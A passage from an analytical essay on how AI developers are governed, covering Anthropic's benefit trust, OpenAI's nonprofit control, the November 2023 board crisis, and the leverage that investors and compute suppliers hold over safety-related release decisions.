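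The founders could not easily end the trust alone either. Under the rule in the top row, an investor with slightly more than 30 per cent of Class A could stop them. They might also fail because of low turnout if the threshold applies to all existing votes, not just those cast. If three-fifths of the other Class A shares voted, all with the founders, the total in favour would be about 84.6 per cent of all general votes.

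The trust may become harder to remove once enough founders leave for their special share to lapse. An 85 per cent threshold would then apply to Class A alone, so holders of just over 15 per cent could block removal by voting against it or, if the threshold covers all existing shares, by not voting. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage. If so, the trust would be hardest to remove when it had the most power, which is reassuring only if the trustees are still choosing good successors by then.

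Anthropic has also planned for someone else acquiring the Class T share. According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. These provisions would be a weak substitute for the trust, because they require directors to balance that purpose against shareholders' interests, and the new holder could choose directors who gave the purpose little weight.

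### OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control

OpenAI reached its present structure after two state governments intervened. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts that OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit all of humanity. After Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, it agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in charge.

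In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds the company's Class N shares. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those have practically no votes. Under OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds its Class N shares. The Foundation can also remove directors. The memorandum does not describe that power as sole, so other shareholders might have it too, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

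The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to create other shares that can vote on directors, except for some shares used in acquisitions. The Foundation therefore has more formal authority than Anthropic's trust, which elects only four of the seven directors and has no direct vote on a merger. The Foundation's board can also decide to give up its Class N shares.

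The attorneys general also obtained a rule that, on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

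The effect of the mission-only rule depends on which decisions directors treat as safety decisions. Suppose testers ask for six more weeks and the sales team wants to launch immediately. If the directors treat this as a safety decision, they must ignore the revenue lost by waiting. If they decide that the completed tests are adequate and only the launch date is unsettled, they could argue that the choice is commercial and consider the revenue. A board that wanted to launch would have a reason to call the choice commercial.

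Bonta also secured a right to 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such a transaction. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. These conditions give the state information and time to object, but they don't require the Foundation to get its permission. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree to end it.

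### The same people on two boards

The Foundation has strong powers over the company, but Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor she interviewed, said Altman had selected the current board himself.

Overlap between the two boards makes it harder for the Foundation to remove the company's directors. Suppose the Foundation had eight directors, six of whom also sat on the company's board. If the other two wanted to replace the company's directors for approving an unsafe release, they would need at least three of those six to vote against their own board. But directors who serve on both boards also see the company's papers firsthand, so the Foundation depends less on what managers choose to tell it.

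The attorneys general tried to keep some of this advantage while adding a little independence. They required the Foundation to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board within a year of the restructuring. One must be the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, initially Zico Kolter, who may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, was appointed to a role at OpenAI in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. A new appointee counts towards the requirement only if they are on the Foundation's board and not on the company's.

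Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Training can remind directors of their duty to the mission, but it cannot give them an independent view of decisions they made as members of the other board.

### A guardian that owns shares

The Foundation is also a major shareholder in the company it oversees. If it owned a quarter of a company worth $1 trillion, a delay that reduced the company's value by 4 per cent would leave the Foundation with $10 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors would not lose that money personally, because a nonprofit has no owners.

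A director who would refuse to rush a release to enrich herself might still hesitate to give up money that could pay for medical research. The mission-only rule should stop the company's directors from weighing that money against safety, because it bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, and the Foundation is a shareholder. The rule offers less protection if directors persuade themselves that the money serves the mission.

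The attorneys general had reasons to protect the nonprofit's stake. Jennings wanted the nonprofit to receive fair financial treatment in the restructuring, and Bonta agreed not to object on the basis that it would. If the nonprofit had given up its interest for too little, charitable wealth would have gone to private investors. Shares can also give an oversight body its own money to hire experts who don't answer to the company. But the larger the stake, the more the Foundation would lose by holding back a valuable model. Anthropic's trust avoids this conflict because its Class T share has no economic rights.

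### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that owning no shares creates a different problem. In Gioino's summary, guardians without a financial stake can impose losses on investors at no cost to themselves. If investors cannot easily remove them, little limits those losses. Investors will then look for other ways to resist, and their resistance may leave the mission worse off than if the guardians had done nothing.

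The main evidence comes from the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that a board of independent directors would protect the brand's social mission. These directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever. In 2021 they announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's shares fell by 8 per cent in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months.

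In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors by giving the Israeli company a permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories Israel controlled, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses so that the directors could no longer impose such costs on it.

The directors clearly ended up with a worse result than the one they had set out to change, since a licence that would have expired became permanent. The harm to investors is harder to measure. The fall in Unilever's shares in the first week is better evidence than the fall over six months, when many other events could have affected the shares of such a large company. The directors also had less power in practice than their agreement with Unilever suggested, because Unilever found a way around them. Investors in Anthropic would find it harder to get around its trust, because the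 trust can elect a majority of the board.

Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, which staff and investors forced the nonprofit's directors to reverse. Fried told Gioino that these directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". Altman stayed, while the directors and many leading researchers who cared most about safety left. This is good evidence that the dismissal failed by the directors' own standards, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI would have been safer if they hadn't dismissed him, because nobody knows what Altman and a sceptical board would have done over the following years.

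Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever given such guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also note that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted the arrangement at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. Both had seen the 2023 crisis from inside, so their choices are some evidence against the arrangement, but founders have an obvious reason not to create a body that could dismiss them.

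### The shareholders' kill switch

Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders could end the trust and remove its directors. He expects this threat to make the trustees back off from anything investors strongly oppose. Suppose removing the trustees would cost investors $10 billion in lawsuits, bad publicity and lost staff. Investors would probably tolerate a delay that cost them $4 billion but fight one that cost $50 billion. If the trustees were easier to remove, removing them would cost less than $10 billion, and they would have to be more cautious about upsetting investors.

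This limit protects investors, but it is a serious weakness for anyone who wants the trust to prevent a catastrophe, because stopping a very dangerous model might cost far more than investors would tolerate. A trust that can insist only on cheap precautions might still do useful work on testing and security, but it would be least reliable when Anthropic had a valuable model that it ought not to release.

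The founders' special share changes the argument Fried made in June 2026, because the first confidential filing Anthropic made that month contained no such share. If the share counts towards the threshold, outside investors can use the kill switch only if the founders join them. The trustees would then have less to fear from investors and more to fear from the founders, who include the chief executive whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise. The trust could withstand an ordinary shareholder revolt, but it might not survive a dispute over releasing a model if founders and investors both wanted the release.

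Fried also thinks the trust has a drawback even when it works, because managers and investors need one more group's agreement before they act. In a fast-moving business, he says, this can "throw sand in the gears". The trust's supporters could reply that slowing some decisions is its purpose. Fried's criticism is stronger if the trust delays ordinary business while dangerous releases go ahead.

### Whether the trust has real power

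The trust's designers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that Anthropic regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". They defended the shareholders' failsafe as a safeguard against trustees who misused their position. Investors might also have been less willing to finance a company if they could never regain control of its board. The designers made the threshold rise over time, which left investors a way out in the early years and strengthened the commitment in later ones.

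The trust could influence decisions without dismissing anyone. A director would probably worry less about investors' reaction to a costly delay if trustees with no shares decide whether she stays. The public would see little of this influence, so a lack of open conflict is poor evidence either way about whether the trust works.

Sceptics have argued that the trust may be powerless, because shareholders can remove it under terms that outsiders could not read. Shortly before the listing, loops thought that this secrecy went beyond the trust agreement. The charter implied that the trust was also party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might have required it to elect directors in particular ways. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether the trustees were free to choose directors.

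The prospectus partly answered this charge by confirming that the trust generally has authority to elect and remove a majority of directors. According to The Standard, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, also hold seats that the trust fills. Anthropic warned that its public purpose may cost shareholders money, but this is only weak evidence that the trust would force a decision that did so, because companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus.

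The disclosures also gave sceptics better reasons for doubt. The main worry had been that investors might abolish the trust. It now appears that the founders have a say in whether investors can do so, and that employees may be able to block the trust's choice for the seat that gives it a majority. Gioino reports that some board decisions also need a supermajority, which four of seven votes may not provide. The trust has enough formal authority to cause Anthropic's managers serious trouble, but Fried pointed out in June 2026 that nobody had yet seen that authority tested.

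## Threats to withhold money or to leave

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as CEO, then agreed to reinstate him under pressure from people who had no vote on the decision. A party without a vote can still pressure a board to reverse a decision. An investor can refuse the next payment or attach a condition to it, a rival can hire the staff, and a large customer can take its business elsewhere. The strength of the threat depends on each side's outside option, which is what it can get without a deal.

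### How much cash a refusal takes

Investors often pay in instalments. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in February 2026 to put another $30 billion into OpenAI. It paid the second $10 billion in July and planned to pay the third in October, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). A company may hire people and order chips before an instalment arrives, so losing one would harm it. But an investor that has signed a contract can't withhold the money just because it dislikes a decision. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentions only one requirement, "customary closing conditions". Investors have more freedom to refuse when a company needs a new funding round, because they haven't yet promised to pay.

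Suppose a developer spends more than it earns, and its main investor will fund the next round only if the board releases a model on schedule. The board wants to delay. If it refuses the investor's condition, the company has a one-in-five chance each month of finding another investor, and it fails if its cash runs out first. With enough cash for two months, the chance of failure is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Each further month of cash multiplies that chance by 0.8.

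| Cash | Months left | Chance of failure if the board refuses | Choice of a board that accepts at most a 20 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2 | 64 per cent | Releases on schedule |
| $400 million | 4 | 41 per cent | Releases on schedule |
| $600 million | 6 | 26 per cent | Releases on schedule |
| $800 million | 8 | 17 per cent | Delays |
| $1.2 billion | 12 | 7 per cent | Delays |

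A board can afford to delay the model if it has $800 million but not if it has $600 million, even if its legal powers and its opinion of the model are the same.

The investor can also lose money by withholding funds. If it already owns $2 billion of shares that would become worthless if the company failed, refusing to fund a company with four months of cash would cost it about $820 million on average. It would be unlikely to refuse over a delay that cost it $100 million, and directors who realised this could ignore the threat. But if the investor could recover nine-tenths of its loss by hiring the company's staff, its expected loss would fall to $82 million. That is less than the delay would cost it, so the directors would have good reason to believe the threat.

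### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the start of the crisis: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Any four could dismiss Altman. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote the directors out. Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion since 2019, based on the amounts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 court ruling in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

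Sutskever testified in that lawsuit in October 2025 that he had been considering for at least a year whether to remove Altman, but had to wait until departures left a board on which most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

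Toner testified that no single event had led to Altman's dismissal and that her concerns included his honesty and his "resistance of board oversight", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). The directors were not trying to stop a particular release, but safety was one of the issues. Sutskever's memo alleged that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about a colleague's view on the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models. Sutskever had heard the allegation, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, from Murati and had not checked it with the colleague. He admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

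On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, removed him and Brockman from the board, and made Murati interim chief executive. They gave Microsoft no details. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the trial that the board had seemed to him "sort of amateur city" (Lopatto 2026, The Verge).

The directors looked for an alternative to bringing Altman back. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday they discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. He didn't know which side proposed it first. He opposed the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, especially Toner. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and expressed excitement, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately. The merger would have given the directors new managers and perhaps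 enough researchers to withstand a walkout, and without it they had little to offer staff who wanted to leave.

OpenAI's executives also told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Staff later claimed the board had replied that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed under oath that Toner had said something to that effect, but more bluntly. He said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but not in those of November 2023.

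On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft settled its hiring of Altman and Brockman late that night, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*. Altman seems to have been unsure of winning. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors saw a text exchange from his time out of office in which he asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

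On Monday the staff sent their letter. According to Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus*, they demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return, and they asked for Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as new independent directors. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signatories as writing that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary, a weaker commitment than many reports suggested. They added that Microsoft had assured them of jobs there.

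Early reports counted about 500 signatures. McKay, in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, recorded more than 650 by late morning, 700 by early afternoon and 737 by evening. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Fan and Nguyen's figure of nearly 670 is close to the midday count. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press had obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

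Sutskever and Murati both signed. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley held out through Monday and into Tuesday. Investors kept pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft signalled that it would not oppose the move, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft stood to do fairly well either way, since it would keep its investment in a working company if Altman went back and gain most of the researchers if he did not.

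The two sides reached an agreement overnight into Wednesday 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive but did not initially rejoin the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman also accepted an outside investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. He regained his board seat in March 2024.

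The staff therefore won what mattered most to them but not everything in their letter. One of the directors they wanted gone remained, and Hurd did not return. Microsoft got less say over the new board than one might expect from its investment. According to Lopatto's report of the trial, Microsoft proposed 14 names, and only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, later became a director.

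### Why nearly everyone signed

Many employees had a financial stake in the outcome. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sale helps explain why employees would sign the letter, but not why they would leave, since their OpenAI shares might have become almost worthless if most of them had gone to Microsoft. Signing made financial sense if it forced the board to back down before anyone had to resign.

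The number of signatures probably also encouraged more people to sign. Employees could expect OpenAI to survive losing a few dozen people, but once most of the staff had signed, anyone who refused risked being left at an empty company and might have felt awkward if Altman came back. The 97 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how many employees felt strongly about him.

When lawyers asked Sutskever about the Saturday after the dismissal, he said he had not been concerned about losing his shares. His lawyer told him not to state their value. At the trial in May 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), though it would have been worth far less in 2023. He said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. That goal is consistent both with caring about the mission and with protecting a large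 shareholding.

Some employees were loyal to Altman. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman returned. But loyalty can't explain why Sutskever and Murati signed. Sutskever had written the case against Altman, and most of its screenshots had come from Murati. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Both knew the accusations well and still thought it better to have him back than to lose the company.

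The revolt was much easier to join because the directors told staff that Altman had not been candid with them but gave no examples. Employees had to weigh a visible threat to their jobs and shares against an accusation they could not assess. Sutskever testified that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had expected employees not to feel strongly about the dismissal. He also had not spoken to several of the witnesses named in the memo, and did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so.

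A fuller explanation from the board might have persuaded some employees, but Altman would have disputed it. He told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and he had not tried to deceive the board. The share sale and the jobs at Microsoft would still have given staff reasons to want a quick settlement. Money and the job offer probably made the threat believable, while the board's silence left few employees with a reason to oppose it.

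The directors knew more than most of the staff and had the formal authority to choose the chief executive, but they lost because they could not make anyone work for the person they chose. Their willingness to let the company collapse might have protected them against a threat to destroy it. Microsoft's offer weakened that protection, because the researchers could have continued the same work at a company where the nonprofit had no authority.

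### Musk's money in 2017 and 2018

Elon Musk had stopped donating to OpenAI six years earlier, during a dispute over who would control it. He was one of the nonprofit's founders and co-chairs and gave it about $38 million in all, according to the court order published by FindLaw. That included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster of specialised chips from 600 to 5,000, which he estimated would cost up to $18 million over the following year. Musk's quarterly donations, which came to $20 million a year, would have covered that but left little for salaries.

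The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise more money, but disagreed about who should run it. OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from the negotiations while it was fighting Musk in court. An associate of Musk reported that Musk would not accept less than 50 to 60 per cent of the equity. Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and the other three founders hold three seats between them, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected that control to decrease as the board grew to perhaps 16 seats, of which he would have four. OpenAI says he also insisted on being chief executive.

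On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give one person absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most kinds of work. Musk had assured them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was close to AGI. They also admitted that they had put off challenging him over control because they expected a good return on their own shares within two or three years.

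Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the founders made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. In another message he said this was "not an ultimatum" to accept the earlier proposal, which he had withdrawn.

OpenAI (2024), published nine months before the emails were, says Musk withheld funding during talks in which he was seeking control. According to Lopatto (2026), Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, wrote in an email that a payment had been ready to go out when he learned that funding was "on pause" until the founders agreed on the right path. That path could have been the company Musk wanted or the nonprofit he said he would accept, so the email is weaker evidence that he paused funding to gain control. The pause put pressure on the founders in either case, but in his own emails of 20 September Musk asked them to commit to the nonprofit,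 not to give him control.

Musk's withholding of money put less pressure on OpenAI than it appeared to, because another donor, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, paid for salaries and operations while Musk's funding was on hold. Musk also kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

In January 2018, Musk told the founders that unless things changed, his involvement would "drop to near zero" and he would publicly distance himself. He suggested greatly expanding either OpenAI or the AI work at his car company, Tesla. OpenAI says that joining Tesla would have immediately given it a $1 billion budget, but that its team didn't want to work there. Musk left the board in February. By December, Altman could tell him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively, and a board with that much cash can turn down almost any single funder.

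The founders had their own reasons to resist. In private notes from September 2017, Brockman called the negotiation their only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked what would take his wealth to $1 billion. He thought Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says Musk quoted such passages selectively and that they read very differently in context. Still, Brockman was evidently thinking about his own finances as well as the danger of one person controlling AGI.

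Musk's donations gave him no formal right to control OpenAI. They gave him influence while the founders couldn't replace the money, but much less once Hoffman stepped in. OpenAI didn't replace it on the scale it wanted until July 2019, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud supplier. Musk later sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit, but a jury found that he had waited too long, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

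### Conditions written into a contract

An investor who threatens to withhold money may be bluffing. Writing the condition into a contract makes the threat more believable, because the company knows before it takes the money what it will lose if it refuses. Investors in OpenAI did this twice after the 2023 crisis.

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* cites a report in which an unnamed source said some investors could renegotiate or take back their money if OpenAI did not complete particular changes to its structure within two years. Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached*, relying on the Wall Street Journal, describes the required change as conversion to a fully for-profit company. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* goes further and says OpenAI would have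 to repay the money. The reports agree that investors could recover funds if OpenAI failed to restructure, but without the contract it isn't clear how many investors had that right or exactly what changes would have satisfied them.

A right to recover money gives investors more leverage as the company spends it. If OpenAI had spent all $6.6 billion by the deadline, it would have needed to raise that much again just to repay its investors, and new investors would have known why it needed the money. Its board would still have been legally free to keep the old structure.

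Investors disliked both the cap on their profits and the charity's control. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who advises on AI funding, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would significantly increase OpenAI's value to investors. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024).

SoftBank's condition is easier to verify because it published the main terms. According to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank agreed on 31 March 2025 to arrange up to $40 billion for OpenAI, $10 billion of which it planned to raise from other investors. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December if it completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise the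 second payment would be only $10 billion, a loss to OpenAI of up to $20 billion.

An economic waterfall is the set of rules on who gets paid, in what order and up to what limit. SoftBank's published condition therefore concerned cash-flow rights and did not mention removing the nonprofit's power to choose directors.

This distinction mattered in May 2025, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether OpenAI now owed investors $26.6 billion plus interest. That figure is probably the $6.6 billion from 2024 plus the $20 billion that SoftBank could withhold. OpenAI could not have owed the $20 billion, because SoftBank had not yet paid it. SoftBank's announcement provides for a smaller future payment, not a refund.

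OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, a year before the reported deadline for the 2024 investors. It replaced the capped profits with ordinary shares, giving investors the change in cash-flow rights they had asked for. The nonprofit kept control, which the attorneys general insisted on and investors could not overrule. SoftBank accepted the result and paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, bringing its stake to about 11 per cent, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

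## Investors that also supply the computing power

SoftBank could withhold only money, which OpenAI might have raised elsewhere. Computing power is harder to replace, because a developer that loses a supplier may wait a year for new chips and then have to adapt its software to them. An investor that also supplies computing power can therefore have more influence than its shares give it. Amazon has no vote, board seat or board observer at Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit, but Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's chips.

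### Where a supplier's influence comes from

Developers order computing capacity long before they need it, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic says that even TSMC, the large Taiwanese chipmaker, has at times been unable to meet demand. A supplier with more orders than chips has to decide whom to serve first. If it fills a rival's order in March and Anthropic's in September, it may delay the training of Anthropic's next model by six months without refusing the order.

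Switching suppliers is expensive too. Anthropic warns that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Rolfes (2026), in PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, estimated that leaving SpaceX's data centres quickly would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. A supplier in that position could demand concessions worth nearly that much before leaving became cheaper for Anthropic.

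The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers, collect payment and keep a fee. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop competing models, and they learn from these sales what Anthropic charges. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that this knowledge could affect how much computing power they allocate to it and how hard they try to sell Claude.

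Some suppliers pay for their shares partly in credits, which the developer can spend only on the supplier's services. Semafor reported in November 2023 that much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was in credits. If it costs a cloud company $600 million to provide $1 billion of computing, it can get $1 billion of shares for $600 million. The developer can't use the credits to pay staff or another supplier, so they do less than cash would to help it manage without the supplier.

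An investor can also tie its funding to purchases of its own services. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion of it immediately, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Amazon also offered $15 billion of financing in three instalments. NDTV Profit says Anthropic must reach computing-capacity milestones to receive them, but capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, citing Amazon's quarterly report, says the credit becomes available as Amazon delivers the computing power. If capefearadvisors is right, a late delivery by Amazon could leave Anthropic short of both computing power and money.

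Several suppliers bought shares in Anthropic when it listed. The Tech Portal names AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as the buyers of $26 billion of non-voting shares, but Anthropic's filing, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*, also includes the memory-chip maker Micron. Nvidia and Alphabet's Google each invested $10 billion, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*, and Google's portion came from money it had already promised. The deal revived the complaint that suppliers invest in a customer that then spends the money on their products, though $26 billion is only about 3 per cent of what Anthropic has agreed to spend.

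### What Anthropic has agreed to pay for

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to The Tech Portal. Even before the money from the listing, that was almost twice the $69.8 billion due within twelve months on its roughly $895.4 billion of commitments. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at an annual rate of about $68 billion, so it has to keep growing for the company to pay its suppliers.

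Anthropic may not have to pay all of the $895.4 billion. Its October filing left the total blank, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Outsiders' tallies mix fixed minimums with estimates and upper limits. Tom's Hardware calculated that the deals named in the filing total between $782 billion and $807 billion, and listed the terms for leaving each one. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs, and Nscale and Lambda rent out Nvidia chips.

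| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | After a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
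| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | After a similar breach, or if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | For $34.9 billion, if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time; otherwise after a breach or missed delivery |
| AMD | Probably more than $20 billion | Only after a similar breach by AMD |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
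| Google and other TPU suppliers, 2028–2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | Not stated |

Anthropic can't simply back out of its contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and AMD, which come to about $495 billion, or roughly three-fifths of the total. Leaving the chips idle would save little, because several of these contracts set minimum payments. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* quotes Anthropic as saying, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

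The SpaceX contract is the only large one that Anthropic can end at will, but SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through xAI, can also end it on the same three months' notice. At full delivery the contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month, while Anthropic's entire computing bill averaged about $1.9 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026, based on a figure in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. If SpaceX gave notice shortly before an Anthropic launch, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity that it normally orders a year or more ahead. SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year in sales unless it found another customer, which might be easy during a computing shortage.

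CNA reports that neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can end their leases unless there is a default. This gives Anthropic less flexibility but more protection, since Broadcom can't lawfully take back the chips just because it dislikes a decision about a model.

### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose a developer's existing products earn $4 billion a month. It owes $3.5 billion a month for computing, whether or not it uses the chips, and has $500 million a month in other costs. A new model would add $1 billion a month to revenue, but the safety team wants to hold it back for six months. Some customers leave for rivals during the delay, so monthly revenue from existing products is $200 million below $4 billion in the first month, $400 million below in the second and $1.2 billion below by the sixth. The developer uses the chips reserved for the new model to serve other customers, which brings in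 $300 million a month.

| Six-month total | Release on schedule | Release six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from existing products | $24 billion | $19.8 billion |
| Revenue from the new model | $6 billion | None |
| Revenue from the freed chips | None | $1.8 billion |
| Computing bills | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Other costs | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Cash gained or lost | $6 billion gained | $2.4 billion lost |

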